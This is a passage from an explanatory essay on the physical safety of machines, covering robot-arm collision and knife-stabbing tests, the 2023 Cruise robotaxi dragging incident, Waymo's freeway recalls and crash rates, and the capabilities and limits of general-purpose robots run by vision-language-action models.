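Building the arm light barely changes the speed limit for hitting a free hand, but raises the limit for a trapped one about fourfold. For contacts shorter than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice as high, which doubles these speeds. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses this higher force limit for a hand and arrives at speeds of 0.26 m/s and 0.32 m/s for two common arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa. The formula gives about the same speeds for a trapped hand and an arm with an effective mass of 10 to 15 kg.

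The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. Zanella and colleagues report that counting half the robot's mass is often too cautious, but that in some postures an arm hits harder than the rule assumes. The formula uses the arm's speed relative to the person, so somebody who swings a hand into a stationary arm at 2 m/s has exceeded the limit.

### Crash tests

DLR engineers led by Sami Haddadin measured what robot collisions do to people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, describes how the engineers had the light arm strike a car-crash dummy at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. They then drove three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, into a simplified model of a head. They rated the blows with the Head Injury Criterion, a score that the car industry calculates from the acceleration of the head.

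At speeds up to 2 m/s, every robot's injury score was in the range that car testers rate as very low. Above a certain weight, making a robot heavier didn't raise its score, and speed mattered far more. The formula for the reduced mass probably explains this, because once a robot is much heavier than a head, m is close to the mass of the head and hardly changes as the robot gets heavier. Even when the largest robot hit the head at 3.7 m/s, the estimated chance of a serious injury was 3.6%. The 54 kg robot scored lower than the light arm because its tool sat on a flange that breaks away on impact, so only 1.4 kg took part in the collision. The team also let the light arm hit people on the head, chest, shoulder and abdomen, and DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) reports impacts at up to 2.5 m/s.

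These scores are reassuring about the brain but can miss broken bones. The forces that Haddadin and colleagues measured were about as large as those that fracture a face. For most bones of the face, they calculated that a sufficiently heavy robot needs only 0.5 to 1 m/s. They also simulated a person whose head or chest could not move back, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact:

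| Robot | Force on a trapped upper jaw at 2 m/s | Compression of a trapped chest at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 kg arm | 1,200 N | 14 mm |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N | 31 mm |
| 235 kg | 5,100 N | 66 mm |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 228 mm |

An upper jaw breaks at about 660 N, so all four robots would break it, though the light arm stays just below that force at 1 m/s. The light arm's low weight protects the chest much better, whereas the heaviest robot would flatten the chest almost completely.

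Torque limits gave less protection than one might expect, because a small torque at the elbow produces a very large force along the arm when the arm is nearly straight. Similarly, a person with almost straight knees can hold up a weight they couldn't lift from a squat. In theory the force has no upper limit as the arm straightens. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that the DLR arm, moving slowly against a trapped head, could break the upper jaw if it touched the head within roughly the last 27 cm before it was fully straight. Collision detection set to react at 5% of the maximum torque reduced this distance to about 2 cm. They also recommend programming the arm never to straighten that far, which would restrict it only slightly. A mechanical stop at the elbow would do the same whatever the software commanded, like the interlocks on the Therac-20.

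No collision detection was quick enough to reduce the force of a fast blow from a hard surface. Softer joints didn't reduce it either, because the weight of the motors is already decoupled from that of the links at the moment of impact. Padding did reduce it. This casts some doubt on Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's proposal to let an arm move faster by programming it to respond as though it were lighter, because a hard blow may be over before the controller can react. In those first moments, people's safety depends on the arm's real weight, its surface, and its speed before the collision.

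### The same arm with a knife

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are for blunt contact. Haddadin and colleagues cite forensic research in which a knife went through bare skin at 76.5 N on average, and through three layers of clothing at 173 N. The permitted force for a hand or a chest is 140 N. Of the 12 body parts in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table, only the face has a limit below 76.5 N. An arm that always stayed within the permitted forces could therefore push a knife through bare skin almost anywhere on the body.

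ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. Zanella and colleagues explain that the permitted forces assume a contact area of no more than about 1 cm², and that the permitted speed is proportional to the area. If the point of a knife touches 1 mm² of skin, the speed limit for a free hand falls by a factor of 100, from 0.69 m/s to about 7 mm/s. This is only a rough guide, because flesh under a blade doesn't behave like a spring, but at that speed an arm would need almost half a minute to move a knife 20 cm.

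At a 2010 conference, Haddadin's team presented experiments in which the light arm cut, punctured and stabbed with household tools, according to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010). Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues give a longer account in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011). They used a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver, each glued into a rigid mounting so that it would not absorb any of the impact.

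In the first tests, the arm moved the kitchen knife at 0.25 m/s towards a point 8 cm inside a block of silicone. Without collision detection, the blade went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N. ISO 10218 recommended that speed for collaborative robots at the time. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new edition still included a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. That may be reasonable for a blunt arm, but the silicone test shows that safety also depends on what the arm is holding.

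The team then tested the tools on a leg of pork. Without collision detection, the robot made deep wounds, some of which could have killed a living person. Bélanger-Barrette, describing a video of the tests, says the robot stabbed at 0.64 m/s, although he calls the meat lamb and the robot a later KUKA model. When the robot repeated the movements at the same speed with collision detection on, the tools went in only slightly or not at all. In the cutting tests, even the scalpel did not get through. Finally, Haddadin held out his own arm for a test with the detection on.

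Software can prevent a stab wound even though it can't soften a harmless bump, because it has more time to react. A hard blow reaches its peak force almost at once, while a knife has to travel through flesh to cause its worst injury. At 0.25 m/s, a blade needs at least 0.14 seconds to go 35 mm deep, and the arm's controller can detect the resistance and stop the arm well within that time.

This makes an arm holding a knife much safer, but it is the same kind of protection as the Therac-25's software checks, because one setting can remove it. Bélanger-Barrette also points out that the tests didn't cover the head or vital organs, where a shallow wound can be more serious. Cutting raw meat takes force, and the robot's joint sensors can't distinguish force from the meat from force from the hand of the person holding it. A threshold low enough to protect the hand might stop the robot from cutting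 the meat, so the robot would need something else, such as a camera, to distinguish them. The DLR researchers had reservations about ever training household robots to use knives.

### An arm and everything it can pick up

Johnson and Verdicchio asked who put the knife in the robot's hand. In these tests the researchers glued it there, but a kitchen robot could pick one up from the worktop.

In the notation x′ = f(x, u, e), a knife on the worktop belongs to the surroundings e. Once the gripper closes on it, the knife moves with the arm as if it were another link. A tool that adds 20 cm extends the DLR arm's reach from 1.1 m to 1.3 m and increases the space within reach by about 65%. The tip of the tool also moves faster than the gripper when the arm swings. But if the arm could pick up the knife, its reachable set included a state in which the knife is stuck in something before the arm touched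 the handle. An inspector who tests the arm on an empty bench, with nothing in its gripper, examines a much smaller set.

Venkatesh Rao's *Can Robots Yearn For Phantom Limbs?* defines a robot's "kinesthetic envelope" as everything it can do by moving and handling things in a particular environment. The same monkey has a far bigger envelope in a forest than on a flat car park, because branches and vines let it swing, climb and throw. Rao warns against dividing the world into a robot and its tools, since a monkey that swings from a branch isn't exactly using a tool, and the hilt of a sword can serve as a club.

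The tabulated speed limits are an example of such an envelope with nothing in the gripper. The DLR arm may move at up to 0.69 m/s when pressing down on a hand in mid-air, but only 0.20 m/s when the hand is over a table. The arm can crush the hand against the table, so the table adds to what the arm can do to a person even though the arm isn't holding it.

Rao also writes that whether something is a tool or part of the background depends on imagination. This describes well how a robot might plan, but not how it might cause an accident. An arm can knock a pan of boiling water off the stove without treating the pan as a tool. If the arm is carrying the pan, the formula for the arm's permitted speed includes the pan's weight but not the water's temperature.

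The new edition of ISO 10218-2 is consistent with Rao's view, because under it the arm is assessed together with its tool and task. This works in a factory where an engineer fits one gripper for one job and can measure its edges. It is much harder for a robot that chooses its own tools, and the robots of 2025 and 2026 do not handle unfamiliar objects reliably. *Physical AI* lists generalisation among the fundamental challenges remaining for robots in October 2026. A robot can recognise an unfamiliar cup without being able to grip it, and a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain.

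A robot that picks up an unfamiliar tool therefore lacks the numbers that its speed limit depends on. The tool's weight goes into m₁, and the sharpness of its edge determines how much force is tolerable. The robot can estimate the weight by lifting the tool, but it would need to recognise that the tool has a blade before it touched anyone.

A robot too clumsy to slice an onion can still drive a knife into something, so clumsiness is little protection in the meantime. The DLR arm stabbed the pork by moving to a preprogrammed point. Those tests were a worst case, though, because the knife was rigidly mounted. A knife in an ordinary gripper might twist or slide backwards before it went in deep, which suggests limiting the gripper's force instead of the arm's.

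A gripper with two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.5 can push a knife forward about as hard as each finger squeezes the handle before the handle slips. The weak chess gripper that would have spared the boy in Moscow squeezes with 5 N, so it would lose hold of a knife long before reaching the 76.5 N needed to pierce bare skin. A kitchen robot has to lift heavier things. To lift a 1.5 kg pan of soup with the same fivefold margin as the chess piece, each finger must squeeze with about 75 N, which is very close to the force needed to pierce skin. If the end of the handle rests against the gripper's palm, the handle won't slip at all. So a household arm that can hold the soup securely is probably also strong enough to stab someone.

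## Driverless cars

A driverless car needs far more power than a kitchen robot, but its software controls fewer parts. Apart from the lights, horn and doors, it controls only the steering, drive and brakes. The car can't pick up a knife or climb stairs, and the jurist Andrea Bertolini has argued that people can list its possible actions in advance. The list would be short, since a car can only speed up, slow down and turn. But it wouldn't show all the ways these actions can kill, because their effects depend on who and what is nearby.

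### Mass and speed

A machine with mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and in a collision some of that energy damages whatever the machine hits.

| Machine | Moving mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J |
| DLR's light arm, at its limit for a free hand | 6.75 kg | 0.69 m/s | 1.6 J |
| Car in a city street | 2,000 kg | 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 125,000 J |
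| Car on a freeway | 2,000 kg | 29 m/s (65 mph) | 840,000 J |

The car in the city has about 700,000 times the kinetic energy of the vacuum cleaner. It is 500 times heavier and about 37 times faster, and the difference in speed multiplies the energy by another 1,400.

Only part of this energy goes into injuring a pedestrian. By the reduced-mass formula that engineers use for robot arms, a collision between a 2,000 kg car and a 70 kg person has an effective mass of 68 kg, so at 25 mph about 4,200 J goes into deforming the person and the car. A 200 kg vehicle at the same speed would still put in about 3,200 J. As in the robot crash tests, speed matters far more than weight unless the person is trapped. Even when a 2,000 kg car is parked, each wheel presses down with about 4,900 N, which is 35 times the force that ISO/TS 15066 permits on a hand.

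A car that has to carry four people across a city cannot be made safe by weakening it, as a chess robot could. Software can reduce the frequency and speed of accidents, but not the weight of the car.

### The collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports with much of the technical detail blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and adds safety criticisms that the investigators had considered outside their task.

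The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove through the intersection while a woman was crossing the far side against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise software had tracked her for half a minute and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

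The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it used these predictions only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, and did not consider what might happen if they hit each other. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the next lane, and its driver fled.

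| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her |
| 0.78 before | She lands about 6.5 m in front of the Cruise car, which is doing 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The software orders the car to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off again |
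| 8.8 after | The car stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before hitting her. After that, it was in what LaValle calls the region of inevitable collision. Human drivers need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

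Exponent also wrote that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures: the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and braking from such speeds takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Koopman seems right that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time. The software applied the brakes too late, although the brakes themselves were good enough.

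### Why the car moved off again

After a collision, the software chose its response based partly on where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.

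The software would have made an emergency stop for an impact at the front, but for an impact at the side it made the car pull over into the outermost lane, out of the traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the car's position and drove it forward.

According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not track them. Her body held the car back and made a wheel spin. The software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car and stopped it, as it would have if the car had been caught on a branch. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. The woman survived with severe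 injuries.

The pullover was a safety feature meant to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition is not guaranteed to have the lowest possible risk. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the manoeuvre increased the woman's risk of further injury and may have caused it. Koopman has no doubt that the manoeuvre made her injuries much worse.

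Koopman suggests that the designers may have wanted cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised Cruise for stranded cars blocking traffic. No response to a crash is safe in every situation, since a car that stays put can hold up an ambulance and one that moves can drag somebody.

Exponent found no failure of the sensors, computers or moving parts, and no software fault that could have contributed. Driving forward 20 feet and stopping is an ordinary action for a car. Any list of a car's possible actions would include it, but no one could predict the harm from that list, because it arose from someone being under the car. Calo's hybrid car in the closed garage was a similar case.

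Remote operators in Arizona had a video link within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Koopman recommends a short wait so that the operators can assess the situation. Cruise instead changed the software in 950 cars, and *ODI Resume* (2025), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, quotes Cruise as saying that the new version would have kept the car still in this collision. An interlock could go further by cutting power to the wheels after any impact until a person restored it. It would not need to determine where the impact was or what the car had hit, which the Cruise software got wrong. The drawback would be more blocked lanes after minor bumps.

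The DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident, partly because the company had not mentioned the dragging when it met officials the day after it happened. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. The company had meant to show officials the full video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing all of it. The officials judging whether the cars were safe therefore lacked the most important fact about the accident. Cruise has since gone out of business.

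### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is now the leading operator. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026. It had begun carrying passengers on California's freeways a year earlier.

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones six times around Phoenix and seven times in the San Francisco area. The company paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes the recall notice, which gives two possible causes, failing to recognise the construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second suggests that the software may have steered cars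 into a closed lane to avoid another danger. Like Cruise's pullover, this would be a protective response that created a new hazard.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. On 11 November the DMV barred them from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country.

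On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first concerns how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this problem, but had no remedy ready when it announced the recall. The second concerns how the cars handle intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software.

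The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The Cruise software had likewise lost track of a person it had detected moments earlier. A human driver in either position would know that a person hidden from view is still there.

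Driverless cars have caused other trouble with the same three controls. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA is looking into whether the remedy worked, since most of the violations came after it. Other cars drove into flooded streets. None of this required an unusual movement. A car passes a stopped school bus the same way it passes a parked lorry, but children may run across the road near the bus.

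### Predicting a fleet

Researchers can estimate how many crashes Waymo's whole fleet will have, even though nobody can say what a particular car will do at the next set of cones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did this for 2021 to 2024. Its main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial bumps by driverless cars, while human drivers often report nothing. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the researchers reviewed 736 reported incidents and kept only the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo cars with no driver had 64 of these over about 50 million miles.

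Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, and would have had about 203 crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had 81% fewer crashes per mile that injured someone. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven too little there for the figure to be reliable.

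Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles and gives a similar result. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.68 per million miles.

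A rate like this lets analysts predict roughly how many crashes a fleet will have, but not when or where each one will happen. At 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, a car driven 50,000 miles a year would have one about every 29 years. The November recalls covered 4,488 cars. If each drove that far, the fleet would have about 150 injury crashes a year, and chance alone would seldom change that total by more than 25 in either direction.

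That margin depends on crashes happening independently, as they roughly do among human drivers, but Waymo's cars all run nearly the same software. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes how a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, because the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. A bad software update could cause the same mistake in thousands of cars at once, and last year's crash rate would not predict it.

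Crashes that kill or seriously injure people are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. In Phoenix, according to the Arizona news article *Data*, Waymo had 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against 0.10 for human drivers. Over the 68.6 million miles that Waymo had driven there, its rate amounts to roughly one crash, compared with about seven for human drivers. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of so few crashes would be under 1%, so the difference is probably real. But one crash is too few to estimate reliably how large the difference is.

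Jacobs also lists several ways in which the IIHS comparison may favour Waymo. The cars kept to slower streets and stayed off freeways during those years. Half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Like the Therac-20's record, each measured rate holds only for the conditions that produced it, in this case the roads and the software.

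Crash rates also leave out dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn caused no collisions, so they did not raise the injury rate. The DMV had good reason to act because people work on foot in those lanes. Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still be a hazard to road workers.

### Limits on where the cars may drive

Regulators also make the fleet more predictable by restricting where it goes. In California, a company needs a DMV permit to run driverless cars and permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) to charge for rides. The conditions in which the cars are approved to drive, including the area, are their operational design domain. The DMV enlarged Waymo's domain in Northern California in November 2025, and Waymo later filed a map of it. The freeway bar was a new restriction on Waymo's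 permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that also require driverless cars to leave an emergency zone and stay out while the incident lasts.

Limits such as a ban on freeways restrict the surroundings the car meets, which are e in x′ = f(x, u, e), much as a closed door keeps a vacuum cleaner away from the stairs. They are also easier to obey than the rule against entering closed lanes, which Waymo's cars kept breaking. The software can keep the car off freeways by comparing its position with a map, because freeways stay in the same place, but to keep it out of a closed lane, the software has to recognise cones, signs and police cars that were not there the day before. The ban also keeps the cars from reaching freeway speeds, at which they would have nearly seven times as much kinetic energy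 as at 25 mph.

But a door is a physical barrier, while a boundary on a map works only if the map is right and the software follows it. Nothing in a Waymo's body stops it from taking a ramp onto the freeway, and one wrongly labelled lane edge helped set the Cruise car moving.

### How a narrow body helps

A car's body limits it to a narrow range of tasks, which makes this kind of testing feasible. A car does little except cover distance on roads, so people can measure its experience in miles. Human drivers do the same job in the same cities, and the IIHS could compare Waymo's driving with 222 billion miles of human driving. Nobody has a comparable count of how often people cut someone while cooking, and a robot that cooks, cleans and lifts would need a separate count for each task.

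Thousands of similar cars also gather evidence quickly, and a correction can reach all of them, whereas human drivers would each have to learn the same lesson separately. After the two collisions with the pickup, Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet between late December 2023 and early January 2024.

The safety of narrow machines can be measured, which is a stronger argument for them than the claim that their bodies keep them harmless, but measuring it depends on companies sharing their data. The IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars but could not work out a meaningful rate, because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage. Evidence of safety also builds up slowly. Cruise described the October accident as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Even if the company had driven exactly five million miles without injuring any pedestrian, that record would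 have been consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one such injury every 1.7 million miles.

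## General-purpose robots run by learned models

Engineers build the body of a dedicated machine, such as a vacuum cleaner, a radiotherapy machine or a driverless car, for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose robot has arms, and often hands, because its maker hopes to sell it for work that its designers didn't list in advance. It can still do only what its parts allow, but its body rules out much less than a Roomba's does, because a hand that can load a dishwasher can also turn a key or light a stove.

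### From pictures and words to movements

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Google's RT-2 was an early example. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, then adapt it to control a robot, as *MotorMind* (2026) explains. The adaptation requires recordings of robots at work. For *RoboColosseum*, a large comparison of robot models, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded robots while people steered them. The operator of one small arm moved a second arm that the first one copied, and the operator of a humanoid wore a virtual-reality headset. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's commands, and the network learns to produce similar commands in similar situations.

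Some models generate commands one after another, much as a language model generates words. Others use a method called flow matching, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, describe one of these. Let y be a short run of commands from a recording, and let ε be a list of random numbers of the same length. During training, a computer mixes the two:

x = (1 − s) × ε + s × y

As s goes from 0 to 1, x travels in a straight line from pure noise, ε, to the recorded movement, y, with velocity y − ε. The network has to work out this velocity from x, s, the camera images and the instruction. For example, if the recorded command turns the elbow by 0.5 radians and the random number is −0.3, then x is 0.1 halfway along, and the correct velocity is 0.8.

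After enough training, the network can generate a list of commands without the recording. It starts from random numbers and follows the velocities it predicts to arrive at the commands. OmniAct plans 31 steps at a time, carries out the first eight, and then plans again from new images. Because every plan starts from new random numbers, a robot run this way may move differently from one time to the next, even if nothing in the kitchen has changed.

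### One model for many bodies

Controlling an arm with seven joints takes more numbers than controlling one with five, and the same numbers would send the two arms to different places. OmniAct therefore receives a description of the arm along with the pictures. The description gives each joint's position relative to each camera, direction of movement, current angle, and connections to the other joints. The output has 12 slots, and an arm with fewer joints leaves some empty.

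Fan and colleagues generated random arms in simulation to teach the model how an arm's shape affects what it should do. The generator was designed to produce realistic arms, but 84.4% of them collided with themselves, and 97.5% of the rest could not grasp a few sample objects. Only about four arms in a thousand passed both tests, so a randomly chosen body is unlikely to be useful. The team kept generating arms until it had more than a million successful recordings from about 800,000 different arms.

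OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 simulated tasks with arms and rooms that were not in its training data. π0.5, an older model trained on real robots, succeeded in 17.8%. When OmniAct was trained on only an eighth of the arms, its success rate fell by 26.8 percentage points. On a real arm of an unfamiliar type, it picked up an object and put it in the right place in 13 of 20 trials. MolmoAct2, which had been trained on that type of arm, succeeded in 7 of 20, though chance could explain the difference. No other model succeeded in any trial, and some moved the arm dangerously.

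The real arm had an unusually long last section. OmniAct sometimes stretched this section out level and swung the gripper round to the target, instead of lifting the object and setting it down. The researchers noticed this during the tests and think it was probably a side effect of how they generated the training data. The model also picked up a knife lying flat on the table by tilting the gripper level with the tabletop and closing it on the blade from the side. Johnson and Verdicchio's question about who put the knife in the robot's hand has an awkward answer here, because the robot picked it up itself, using a grasp that nobody had programmed.

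Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a newer model from the company that made π0.5. It learned from many kinds of robot, from videos of people, and from failed attempts labeled as poor. The company had it fold laundry with two heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included*, it succeeded with 80% of T-shirts. Skilled human operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, did about as well when they first tried the task by controlling the same arms.

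The company also asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had never demonstrated to it. The robot got partway through by itself and did much better when someone talked it through the steps. The company then searched the training data to find where the model's knowledge of air fryers came from. After a long search, it found two recordings of a robot closing one and some data from a public collection. A manufacturer that discovers its robot's abilities by testing them, and can only explain them afterwards, cannot list everything the robot can do before selling it.

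### Success rates on unfamiliar tasks

Other companies released models for whole humanoids in 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control anything from a tabletop arm to a humanoid, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own success rates for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Apollo picked things up from a table in 68.4% of tests and from the floor in 45.7%. EngineAI (2026), a Chinese humanoid maker, announced in November that its model succeeded on 90% of instructions that contained combinations it had not seen before.

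Companies choose their own tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran a broader one in September and October 2026, with paid operators in offices, homes, parks, food courts and factories. At each of 124 sites, an operator made up tasks from whatever was at hand, and two models attempted each task in turn, without the operator knowing which was which. The team compared five vision-language-action models and three general AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. (Some of the researchers had helped to build one of the competitors, MolmoAct2.)

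No model completed more than 13% of the tasks in any of the six categories, such as picking and placing or opening and closing. The models completed 30.7% of the tasks that the operators rated 4 or lower for difficulty on a scale of 1 to 10, and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. The general models did at least as well as the specialised ones. A general model got further in 394 of 901 direct comparisons, a specialised one got further in 265, and the rest were ties.

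The specialised models did far better after practice. The team gave each model 100 recordings of a task on the robot it would use, and then 25 attempts. Each robot had five tasks, and the next table gives the average success rates.

| Robot | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap small arm | 82% | 37% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84% | 16% |
| A pair of YAM arms | 94% | 20% |
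| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% |

All 625 attempts by the five models on the G1 humanoid failed, although the models usually completed some of the steps. The tasks included carrying a box, folding a towel and hanging up keys. Human operators had done each task 100 times through the same robot to make the recordings, so its body was capable of them and the models lacked the skill to use it.

A model's good result on one robot was also weak evidence of how it would do on another. The model that came first on both the Franka and the YAM arms made less progress on the humanoid than three of the others. The models' rankings on the four robots agreed at only 0.24, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, though the tasks also differed between robots. Operators twice stopped a model's tests on the YAM arms because they had become unsafe, once after a single attempt at opening a drawer.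 A regulator who approved a model after watching it on one robot would therefore have little evidence of how it would behave on another.

### What the hardware still prevents

In *Embodied AI*, their 2025 survey of the risks of such robots, Perlo, Robey and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers are only slowly pairing the new models with hardware good enough to use them. One difficulty is touch. As *Physical AI* points out, a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding anything, so the robot needs further evidence, such as pressure on its fingertips, to determine whether the grasp is secure.

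Strength is another limit. NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough Aims To Take Humanoid Robots From Simulation* (2026) describes the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for researchers that its makers plan to deliver in early 2027. It is 1.40 m tall, weighs 40 kg and can lift 3 kg with each arm. The DLR arm weighs a third as much and lifts 15 kg, but it does not have to carry legs, a battery or a second arm.

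The fullest accounts of these limits come from people who sell the parts or the robots. *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware* (Friedrich, 2026), written by an employee of the chip maker Allegro MicroSystems, explains why extra joints do not simply add ability. Each joint needs a motor, electronics and sensors, and the robot uses energy to carry them, which drains the battery sooner. Thicker cables would run cooler but add weight. The power a cable delivers is voltage times current, and the heat it gives off grows with the square of the current. For the same power, raising the voltage from 12 to 48 volts cuts the current to a quarter and the heat in the same cable to a sixteenth, so designers are moving to 48 volts. Motors also send a surge back into the electronics when they brake suddenly, because they then act as generators.

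Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, published *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* in August 2026. The article, whose author holds shares in the company, argues that larger machines are weaker for their weight, because doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section of its parts by only four. Hands are the hardest part because a finger needs a strong pull in a thin space. The article therefore predicts that motors in the forearm will pull on tendons, as human muscles do, and that owners will have to replace the tendons as they wear out.

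Google's results fit this account. With five-fingered hands, Apollo unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of tests, but it screwed in a bulb in only 36% and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. Unscrewing a bulb is more forgiving because the bulb is already in its thread. Screwing one in requires finding the thread, which people do largely by feel. However, the figures don't show whether the failures came from a poor sense of touch or a poorly trained model.

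### What a human-shaped body permits

People built stairs, door handles, lifts, tools and kitchens for their own bodies. Agility Robotics argues that a robot with two legs, an upright torso and two arms at shoulder height can work in those places without anyone rebuilding them, and can reach from the floor to a high shelf. The company expects such robots to look less like people as engineers understand the task better, and it sees no need for exactly human proportions or five fingers.

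What a robot can do with its body depends less on how many fingers it has than on which objects around it it can use. These objects are part of the surroundings, e in x′ = f(x, u, e). A robot vacuum can use little of what is around it, while a humanoid can use nearly every object made for human hands. Neither can fly by its own power, but a humanoid could in principle sit down at the controls of an aircraft. It could also pick up a telephone or type on a laptop, so removing its radio would not cut it off from the network.

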